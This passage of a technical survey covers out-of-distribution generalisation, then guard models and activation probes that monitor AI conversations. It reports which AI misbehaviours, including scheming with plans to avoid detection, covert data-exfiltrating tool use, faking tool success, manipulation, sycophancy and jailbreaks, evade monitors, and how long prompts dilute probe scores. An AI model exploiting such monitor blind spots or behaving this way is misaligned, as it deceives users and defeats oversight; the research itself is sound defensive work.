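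Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such cases. They trained between 710 and 4,200 classifiers per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each one labelled correctly. They then used gradient descent to select a subset of those examples on which classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be less accurate. The table shows the largest subsets they found where the correlation between the two accuracies was about −0.3 or lower.

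| Dataset | Task | Shifted examples | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | finding or no finding | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| CivilComments | toxic or not toxic | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | tumour or normal | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife species | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| PACS | objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

The correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays, but −0.60 on the subset of patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Classifiers that improved overall tended to get worse on these patients.

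To check that the negative correlation was not just a result of searching for one, Salaudeen and colleagues selected each subset with one group of classifiers and measured the correlation on others. It stayed negative, though it was weaker when the two groups had different architectures. The correlation was close to zero on the images that classifiers most often got wrong, so the subsets are not simply the hardest examples. The search also found little in PACS. It cannot identify the shortcut, and for tissue images in particular, the researchers had no good description of what the selected examples have in common.

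These findings help explain why *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found, surprisingly, that standard training, done carefully, performed as well on seven datasets as any of the methods it tested that were designed for distribution shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the popular benchmarks do not contain shifts that make a shortcut harmful. If so, a method that avoids the shortcut will not score better on them than a network that relies on it.

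Mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make in-distribution and shifted accuracy negatively correlated, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows. The linear classifier of Puli and colleagues failed in a similar way.

### A bound with three terms

Theory offers a different kind of prediction. In 2007 Shai Ben-David and others published a bound on error after a shift, which they extended in 2010. Apart from the error that comes from estimating its terms on finite samples, it can be written for every rule h in a class as

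error of h on new inputs ≤ error of h on the training distribution + divergence + λ.

The divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, based on how often pairs of rules in this class disagree. It is the largest difference, over all pairs, between how often the two rules disagree on new inputs and how often they disagree on training inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on the two distributions that a single rule in the class can achieve. If the same input should get one label in training and the other in use, no rule can do well on both, and λ is large.

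The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. If h is wrong on a new input, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. The error of h on new inputs is therefore at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
2. That rate of disagreement exceeds the rate on training inputs by at most the divergence.
3. On training inputs, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as the sum of their two errors there.

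Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

The red-pixel example shows how the bound can fail to help. If a class contains both "cat or dog" and its XOR with the pixel colour, and every new image has a yellow pixel, the two rules never disagree in training and always disagree on the new images. The divergence is therefore 100%. The plain "cat or dog" rule is right on both sets of images, so λ is 0. The bound is then 100% for both rules, although the plain rule makes no errors. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues is less strict, because it requires the distributions to match only on the features that the learned and true rules use.

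Researchers often use a simpler divergence, which measures how well a rule from the class can tell new inputs from training inputs. They can estimate this divergence without labels, but they need labels to estimate λ.

### Twelve thousand networks in unfamiliar domains

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested whether the bound predicts which networks cope with a shift. They trained about 12,000 image classifiers in the standard way on three datasets, each divided into several domains:

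- **RotatedMNIST:** handwritten digits turned by different angles.
- **PACS:** seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- **VLCS:** five kinds of object in four collections of photographs.

The researchers trained networks on some domains and tested them on others. For each combination of domains, they tried 100 random choices of settings such as learning rate and weight decay. They computed the measures on half of the data from each new domain and measured the error on the other half.

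The bound was loose mainly because the divergence was large. λ was usually small, so one simple classifier on the networks' internal features could have worked well on both the old and the new domain. But another simple classifier could easily tell the two domains apart from the same features. The divergence counts every difference between domains that the class can detect, even though only differences that affect the label matter.

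Vedantam and colleagues then ranked networks by each measure and compared the ranking with their true errors, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. One version of the bound reached 0.51 with λ included and 0.15 without it, but computing λ requires labels that could be used to measure the error directly.

The first column of numbers below is for each measure alone. The second is for the measure combined with in-distribution error, using a formula fitted separately for each set of conditions.

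| Measure | Alone | With in-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution error | 0.712 | – |
| Entropy of the predictions on new inputs | 0.734 | 0.812 |
| Change in which weights affect the output most | 0.441 | 0.727 |
| Sensitivity of the outputs to the input | 0.420 | 0.834 |
| Path norm | 0.390 | 0.712 |
| Distance between old and new features | 0.283 | 0.829 |
| Divergence from the 2010 bound | 0.154 | 0.772 |
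| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.713 |

Path norm and sharpness, which had been among the better predictors of in-distribution error, added almost nothing to predictions of error in new domains once in-distribution error was included. Vedantam and colleagues suggest that path norm correlates with error in new domains mostly because it predicts in-distribution error.

Entropy is high when a network spreads its probability over several labels and low when it is confident in one. It was the only single measure that predicted accuracy better than in-distribution error did, and its advantage came from the rotated digits (0.853 against 0.744). On PACS and VLCS, in-distribution error was the better predictor. For networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees, in-distribution error is the same whether the new digits are upright or turned by 15 degrees. Entropy was lower on the digits turned by 15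 degrees, and the networks were also more accurate on them.

Sensitivity to the input was even less consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 on the digits and about zero on the other two datasets. The high figures in the last column depend on fitting a separate formula for each domain, which requires already knowing the errors of many other networks in that domain.

### Choosing a network for corrupted images

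A developer who has no data from the new distribution must rely on measures computed from clean data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested how well such measures predict accuracy when the image quality changes but the classes do not. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10: a simple three-layer network, a 32-layer residual network and a Network in Network. The shifted images came from CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions such as noise and fog, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of small perturbations.

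They first computed the Kendall score of each measure among networks that differed in a single setting. Sharpness measures tended to have positive scores on both clean and shifted images. Several other families predicted the in-distribution gap weakly but did better on the shifted one. These included measures of gradients during training and measures of calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

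The improvement was uneven. Calibration measures averaged 0.355 on corrupted images for Network in Network but only 0.044 and 0.092 for the other two architectures. For Network in Network, many measures were no better than chance at comparing networks with different learning rates, but they were more reliable when only the weight decay differed.

Nakai and colleagues do not establish why success on clean images did not carry over to noisy ones. One plausible reason is that the clean and noisy gaps depend on different properties of a network. Noise changes pixels in ways not found in the training images, so the error on noisy images also depends on how strongly the scores react to such changes. Clean test images provide little information about this sensitivity. The size of the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the pixels, measures it more directly.

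They then used each measure to choose one network from a group with the same architecture, and compared the choice with the best one available. The target was the generalisation gap on the shifted images. Regret is the cost of choosing the wrong network:

normalised regret = (gap of the chosen network − smallest gap) / (largest gap − smallest gap).

Regret ranges from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst. If three networks have gaps of 22, 26 and 42 points, choosing the second gives a regret of (26 − 22)/(42 − 22) = 0.2. The table gives averages over 26 groups.

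| Basis for the choice | Mean regret | 95% interval | Choices among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by the size of the weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Size of the input gradient | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Plain sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
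| Calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |

Choosing networks by the best measures gave about a third of the regret of choosing at random. The advantage of these measures over clean validation accuracy is much less certain, because the intervals overlap widely and some of the 26 groups contain the same networks. Choosing by clean validation loss gave a slightly higher average regret than choosing at random, even though the loss is computed on the same images as the validation accuracy.

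As with the margin regressions, a small gap does not guarantee high accuracy. A network that scores 80% in training and 50% on shifted images has a smaller gap than one that scores 100% and 60%. The main analysis included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. This should reduce the problem, since such a network can mislabel at most about 1.4% of its training images. Nakai and colleagues still warn against using their results to choose the most accurate network. They did not fix the 0.01 limit in advance, and some comparisons between families of measures changed when they removed it. They also limit their conclusions to artificial changes and small convolutional networks, leaving out natural shifts and transformers.

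### Features that transfer to new classes

A different kind of shift introduces new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, froze them and trained a new linear classifier on their last hidden layer to recognise CIFAR-100 classes. They wanted to predict the new classifier's accuracy using only the CIFAR-10 images.

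The features of all images in one class form a cloud of points. The effective dimension D of the clouds is roughly the number of directions in which they extend, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. It is part of a formula for how easily a linear classifier can separate P clouds:

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

N is the smallest number of randomly chosen dimensions that keeps the clouds separable at least half the time, so a smaller N means they are easier to separate. R is the effective radius of the clouds, and Ψ, called the utility, lies between 0 and 1. With two classes, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, reducing the effective dimension from 10 to 5 lowers N from 11.1 to 5.6. Squeezing each class into fewer directions therefore makes the original classes easier to separate, if the radius and utility stay the same.

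The networks with a lower effective dimension or a lower utility did worse on the new classes. Chou and colleagues report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes for five architectures. The correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself were between 0.12 and 0.76. They interpret a low dimension as a sign of overspecialised features. A network can discard information that does not help to separate its ten classes but may help to distinguish the new ones. The winning entry of the 2020 contest, by contrast, treated tightly grouped classes as a sign of good in-distribution generalisation.

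The finding also held for networks that other developers had trained. Chou and colleagues examined 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. The researchers predicted which set would do better on nine other image datasets. Predictions based on effective dimension and utility were right in 73% of cases, whereas choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right in only 37%.

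This test trains a new linear classifier on labelled examples of the new classes, so it measures how reusable the features are, not how accurate the original classifier would be if its inputs changed.

### Estimates from unlabelled inputs

Once a classifier is in use, its developer often has plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, which Saurabh Garg and others introduced in 2022, turns such inputs into an estimate of accuracy:

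1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled in-distribution examples, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed, say 0.7.
3. Count how many of the new inputs exceed the same level. If 75% do, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The method assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way after the shift. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, instead make ten altered copies of each new input and record the share that receives the most common label. If a classifier labels eight of the ten copies "cat", the input scores 0.8. In tests with more than 3,000 image and text models, a higher average score went with higher accuracy on shifted data.

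*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares the predictions of pairs of networks. When networks' accuracy on shifted inputs is linear in their in-distribution accuracy, the rate at which two networks agree on shifted inputs is also linear in their in-distribution agreement, and the two lines nearly coincide. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted inputs from its in-distribution accuracy.

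The red-pixel example shows that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Suppose a developer has labelled images with red pixels, unlabelled images with yellow ones, and a classifier that has learned "cat or dog". Its accuracy on the yellow images is 100% if the correct labels follow the plain rule and 0% if they follow the XOR rule. The developer's data are the same either way, so any estimate is at least 50 points off in one of the two cases. Garg and his co-authors proved more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, identifying a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs is as hard as identifying the best possible classifier for them.

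In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. They again used Spearman's correlation to measure how well each method ranked the models by accuracy. For the last three datasets in the table, the shifted data consisted of the group on which classifiers do worst.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Stability under alterations |
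|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.818 |
| ImageNet, re-collected | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.845 |
| CivilComments | 0.806 | 0.818 | not tested |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | −0.513 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.219 | 0.473 | −0.194 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.392 | 0.162 | 0.027 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert), worst group | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.786 |

ATC and agreement each scored above 0.7, the benchmark's threshold for an effective method, on about two thirds of the datasets. They did best on artificial corruptions and re-collected test sets, where ordinary test accuracy often predicts accuracy well too. On Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no accuracy line, agreement ranked the models in roughly the wrong order.

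Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains the failures on the worst groups. In CelebA, standard networks tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, and ATC would count many of these errors as correct answers. To check whether the methods struggle with narrow groups in general, Yu and colleagues tested five methods separately on each of the seven kinds of object in PACS, where the groups do not depend on a strong shortcut. The average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79.

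## Guard models tested on harms absent from their training data

A guard model is a classifier that reads a conversation with an AI model and labels it safe or unsafe. Developers usually make one by further training a pretrained language model on labelled conversations. The guard learns what counts as unsafe from these conversations, but some harms that appear in use will be missing from them.

*Llama Guard* (2023) describes an early guard model from Meta that receives a list of prohibited categories together with the conversation. It scored 0.945 out of 1 on prompts from its own test set, 0.847 on a test set from OpenAI and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a later version with 13 hazard categories, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. Its developers also added data for other languages and the use of software tools.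 To get more unsafe examples, they prompted a language model not to refuse harmful requests and used Llama 3 to label its replies.

### Setting the threshold

A guard gives each conversation x a score S(x), such as the probability that it is unsafe, and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold t. The developer first decides what false positive rate α is acceptable, then chooses t so that

P(S(x) > t) = α for safe conversations.

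With 10,000 safe conversations and α = 1%, the threshold lies between their 100th and 101st highest scores. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that score above this threshold.

A strict limit on false alarms can greatly reduce recall. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a guard from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on nine sets of prompts and replies. When the guard wrote out its reasoning first, it caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts at the default threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning improved the guard's overall accuracy but pushed its scores towards 0 and 1. Many wrong verdicts had the same near-certain scores as correct ones, so no threshold could separate them.

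### A benchmark with seven held-out failures

Harms that are new to a released guard are hard to find, because developers train guards on very large safety datasets. If researchers do find one, developers will probably add it to the next training set. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guards on data that excluded several known kinds of failure. Their benchmark is called MOOD ("Misalignment Out Of Distribution").

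The guards learned from 85,164 labelled conversations. The user prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent. Another scored how harmful each reply was, and that score determined the label.

The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters.

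| Test set | What happens in the conversation | Conversations | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | unsafe replies like those in training | 784 | 90.8 |
| Controlling | the assistant subtly steers the user into self-damaging actions | 1,499 | 82.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | the assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 2,203 | 49.9 |
| Jailbreaks | a user gets round the assistant's safety training | 583 | 46.3 |
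| Scheming | the assistant's reasoning contains a hidden harmful aim and a plan to avoid detection | 1,006 | 37.1 |
| Hidden tool use | the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to send away the user's data | 1,488 | 2.8 |
| Missing tools | the assistant pretends that a failed or non-existent tool worked | 1,458 | 0.6 |
| Insecure code | the assistant writes code with security flaws | 1,998 | 0.0 |

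To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues gave a language model the defining property of each failure and asked it to look for that property in samples of the data. It found the property in 92.8% to 100% of the test conversations and in 0.3% to 7.8% of the guard's training conversations. The researchers attributed most of the training matches to the language model's mistakes. The 7.8% was for controlling replies, which the guard also caught most often, so this failure may have been more familiar to the guard than the others. The test and training conversations overlapped too much in length and reading level for the guard to identify the failures by either.

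### What the recall figures mean in use

The paper reports an average recall of 38.8% for the guard, but this includes the familiar harms. The average over the seven new failures alone is 31.3%. *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, the benchmark's public ranking, averages only over the new failures.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its harmless conversations resemble the safe ones used to set the threshold.

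| Kind of harm | Recall | Harmful conversations caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90.8% | 91 | 9 | about 10,000 |
| The paper's average | 38.8% | 39 | 61 | about 10,000 |
| Seven new failures only | 31.3% | 31 | 69 | about 10,000 |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0 | 100 | about 10,000 |

The number of false alarms is the same in every row because it depends only on the harmless conversations. The total number of alarms therefore falls only slightly, from about 10,090 for familiar harms to 10,030 for the new ones. An operator who watched only that total would probably not notice that the guard had started to miss most of the harm.

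A filter that flagged 1% of all conversations at random would catch about 1% of each kind of harm. The guard caught a smaller share of the conversations with insecure code or missing tools, so it must have rated most of them as safer than some ordinary safe ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard did badly on missing tools because it may have learned that all tool calls are safe. In the training data, these calls always succeeded and had the label "safe".

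In the scheming, sycophancy and controlling tests, the user prompts came from the same source as in training and only the replies were unusual. Average recall was 56.6% on these three tests, compared with 12.4% on the four with unfamiliar prompts. The lowest scores may therefore reflect unfamiliar formats, such as code and records of tool use, as well as unfamiliar harms.

### Adding a detector of unfamiliar input

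A guard model can confidently score an unfamiliar conversation as safe. Feng and colleagues therefore combined a guard model with detectors that measure how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not it seems harmful.

One detector uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict the safe training conversations token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the n tokens of a new conversation the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the usual definition is

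perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n ).

A conversation has a perplexity of 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4, and 8 if every token has a probability of 1/8. If 3 tokens in 100 have a probability of 1/1,000 and the rest stay at 1/4, the perplexity is only about 4.7. This explains why perplexity helped with sycophancy, where flattering words run through the whole reply, but not with tool deception, where only a few tokens are unusual.

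The other detector uses the guard's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of the conversation. It fits a multivariate normal distribution to the activations from safe training conversations. If this distribution has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation vector a is

√( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation is from the mean, in units of the standard deviation in each direction. Suppose safe conversations vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first and 0.5 in the second. A conversation 4 units from the mean in the first direction alone has a distance of 1, but one 4 units away in the second alone has a distance of 8.

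The combined score is

S(x) = guard score + λ × detector score.

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar harms at a 1% false positive rate. They did not use the new failures to choose it. The last column of the table shows how each combination classified 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili.

| Monitor | Average recall in the paper (%) | Average over the seven new failures (%) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged (%) |
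|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1 | 36.3 | 10.9 |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8 | 38.1 | 98.4 |
| Guard and both detectors | 45.7 | 39.2 | 97.8 |

With both detectors, the monitor would miss about 61 of 100 harmful conversations of the new kinds instead of 69. Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, and from scheming, where it rose from 37.1% to 51.4%. Recall on insecure code and on both kinds of tool deception stayed below 3%. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.5%, the detectors raised the paper's average by no more than 2.3 points. Taking the highest score from five guards did not help, because the guards nearly always agreed.

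The Swahili result shows that treating unfamiliar conversations as suspicious can cause many false alarms. If 1% of the million conversations were harmless and in Swahili, the Mahalanobis detector would flag about 9,800 of those, roughly doubling its false alarms. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the share of Swahili conversations it flagged fell to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall on the harmful test sets. Developers can evidently correct such a mistake with little data once they have found it. But the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't test whether the added data also makes harm in Swahili harder to detect.

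*Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) argues that detectors using a classifier's own features have a more basic problem, because the classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane with some of those features. In MOOD, however, the trained guard's activations worked better than those of the original language model, with an average recall of 44.8% against 39.4%. Training on safety labels had evidently not removed all the information about unfamiliar conversations, and may have made some of it easier to use.

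### Larger guards

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models from two families. The averages below cover only the seven new failures.

| Base model | Guard alone (%) | Guard and both detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 31.3 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 21.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 24.0 | 31.7 |
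| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 28.5 | 37.0 |

Larger guards did better, but the smallest Qwen guard with detectors slightly outperformed a guard without detectors that was about 20 times larger. The largest Gemma model gained little from the detectors. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, did not suit this model. Without a detector, no guard of any size caught any insecure code.

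Size also explains little about how well released guards perform. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests whether guards recognise harmful jobs for AI agents when the jobs are split into harmless-looking steps. The best guard flagged 27% of the jobs when given all the steps. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, flagged between 15% and 17%, which the paper attributes to their training distribution rather than their capacity.

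*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 released guards on 79,331 texts and found recall between 16% and 84%. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was only 0.21, which could easily be chance with 14 models. However, the comparison did not hold the false positive rate constant. The guard with the highest recall also flagged about 46% of the safe texts, while a guard five times its size caught only 25% of the unsafe texts and flagged about 21% of the safe ones. Some of the difference in recall therefore comes from where the developers set the threshold.

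### More varied training data

Production guards are trained on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's guards were, which might help them recognise new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the test failures to the training data and measured recall on those left out. They trained a single guard with all six failures other than the one being tested, and also six guards with one of those failures each, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Both methods benefit if two failures happen to be similar, but only the single guard can learn from the combination. The table gives recall in per cent for Gemma 2 9B.

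| Failure left out of training | Original guard | Any of six guards, one extra failure each | One guard, six extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
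| Average | 31.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some failures but can't be relied on. The single guard was clearly better than the six separate ones only on scheming and hidden tool use. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, though, because six guards with a 1% false positive rate each could together flag up to 6% of safe conversations.

In the same study, training on the other failures raised average recall on the new ones by more than adding both detectors did, for all six base models. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 51.8% after this training and 39.2% with the detectors added. But the training requires labelled examples of six further kinds of failure, and some of the gain comes from similarities between the test sets, such as the two kinds of tool deception.

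### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the performance of classifiers that detect malicious prompts is overstated when the test set comes from the same sources as the training data. The benchmark contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The classifiers were activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input.

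The usual test sets aside a random part of every dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin compared the two methods by AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

| Language model | AUC, usual test | AUC, whole dataset left out |
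|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On the six datasets that came with their own test sets, the Llama model's accuracy was 1 to 25 percentage points lower when the classifier had not trained on the dataset being tested. For example, it correctly labelled 99.2% of ordinary business emails after training on others from the same collection, but 82.6% without them. Recall on two datasets of plainly harmful requests was 90.8% for one and 42.8% for the other. When Fomin left both out, so that the classifier had trained on no dataset of this kind, their combined recall fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

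A likely reason is that a classifier can partly rely on recognising which dataset a prompt came from instead of detecting malicious content. Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same kind of internal features with 96.6% accuracy.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The test compares each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when each dataset is left out in turn. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out, which suggests that they were artefacts of particular datasets. The figure was 44% for the Gemma model. For Llama,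 it ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the threshold for lost weight.

These 14 features do not fully explain the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it. Removing all of them lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that identify them, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies malicious prompts, so removing the dataset information also damages the information needed to detect those prompts.

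Released classifiers can fail in the same way. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports one whose F1 score fell from 0.721 to 0.004 when the prompts came from a different source. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

### How far the results apply to production guards

MOOD's recall figures do not predict the recall of a commercial guard, because its developers have probably trained it on several of the seven failures and on a much wider range of prompts than HH-RLHF contains. Many released guards also accept a written policy as input, so an operator can describe a new harm without retraining them. MOOD's main guards had no such policy. Feng and colleagues gave written principles to models trained only to follow instructions, but these models did much worse than the guards, probably in part because they had no safety training.

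Some guards generalise to new topics. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), a guard recognised three of four risk topics left out of its training about as well as it did after full training. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. However, the omitted topics came from the same dataset as the training data, so the format and style of the prompts were familiar.

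A change of format alone can cause a released guard to fail. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 score between 66% and 86% on ordinary prompts and replies, but 10% on records of agents' actions and 4% on a test of whether behaviour broke a stated policy. They then rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and agent records, and trained the guard to treat versions of the same case alike. Its score rose to 66% on agent records and 65% on the policy test, with almost no loss on ordinary prompts and replies. They do not claim that the method helps with new kinds of harm.

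The closest evidence from production comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which followed the security company Sangfor's guard model between April and June 2026. The guard's roughly 200,000 training records did not cover requests for help with gambling. On a test set taken mainly from live traffic, the guard caught 42.6% of these requests and wrongly flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. After the company added 2,740 targeted examples to the training data, the guard caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%.

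The new harm was therefore easy to learn once someone had identified it. For comparison, Ming and colleagues tested an existing detector of unfamiliar input. It flagged nothing in two other new categories, both kinds of misinformation, because the texts looked like ordinary traffic. Their own detector compares the meaning of each conversation with its nearest training examples and sends clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations to human reviewers. They report that the company still learns of such gaps mainly from its customers.

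## Activation probes used as misuse filters

A guard model rereads each conversation after the main model has processed it, which can double the cost of a service if the guard is about as capable as the main model. An activation probe, like the ones Fomin tested on malicious prompts, reuses the main model's computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed with Gemini.

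### What a probe computes

Each layer of a language model produces activations for every token of a prompt. Let xⱼ be the list of activations for token j at one chosen layer. A linear probe gives the token a score of w · xⱼ, where w is a list of learned weights. The simplest probe averages these scores over the n tokens of the prompt:

prompt score = (w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ)/n + b.

The probe flags a prompt if the prompt's score exceeds a threshold. It is a linear classifier like the one for papayas, with the language model's activations as inputs. Training changes only w and b, not the language model.

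A linear probe that reads 5,000 activations per token needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas a large language model needs billions. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, while adding almost no computation.

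### Which shifts the Gemini probes had seen

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on some of the conditions they expected in use and kept others for the final test.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Setting the threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless security questions, in one or several turns | yes | no | yes |
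| Attacks that develop over several turns | yes | no | yes |
| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks inside long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attacks disguised to avoid detection | no | no | yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. The familiar kinds of prompt also differed somewhat between columns. For example, the ordinary requests were all about coding in the final test but not in the data used to set the threshold. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a request with public code, and those containing ordinary requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They left long prompts out of training because storing and loading so many activations takes a lot of resources.

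Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted average of the error rates. The false-alarm rate on ordinary requests had ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate, and 25 times the weight of the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. Each kind of probe was trained from 100 random starting points, and the version that did best on the threshold-setting data was kept.

### Why long prompts hide an attack

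Suppose that a probe gives each of 50 harmful tokens a score of +4 and every other token a score of −1, and that it flags prompts with a score above 0. The averages for a short and a long prompt are:

- 100 tokens: (50 × 4 − 50 × 1)/100 = 1.5
- 10,000 tokens: (50 × 4 − 9,950 × 1)/10,000 = −0.975

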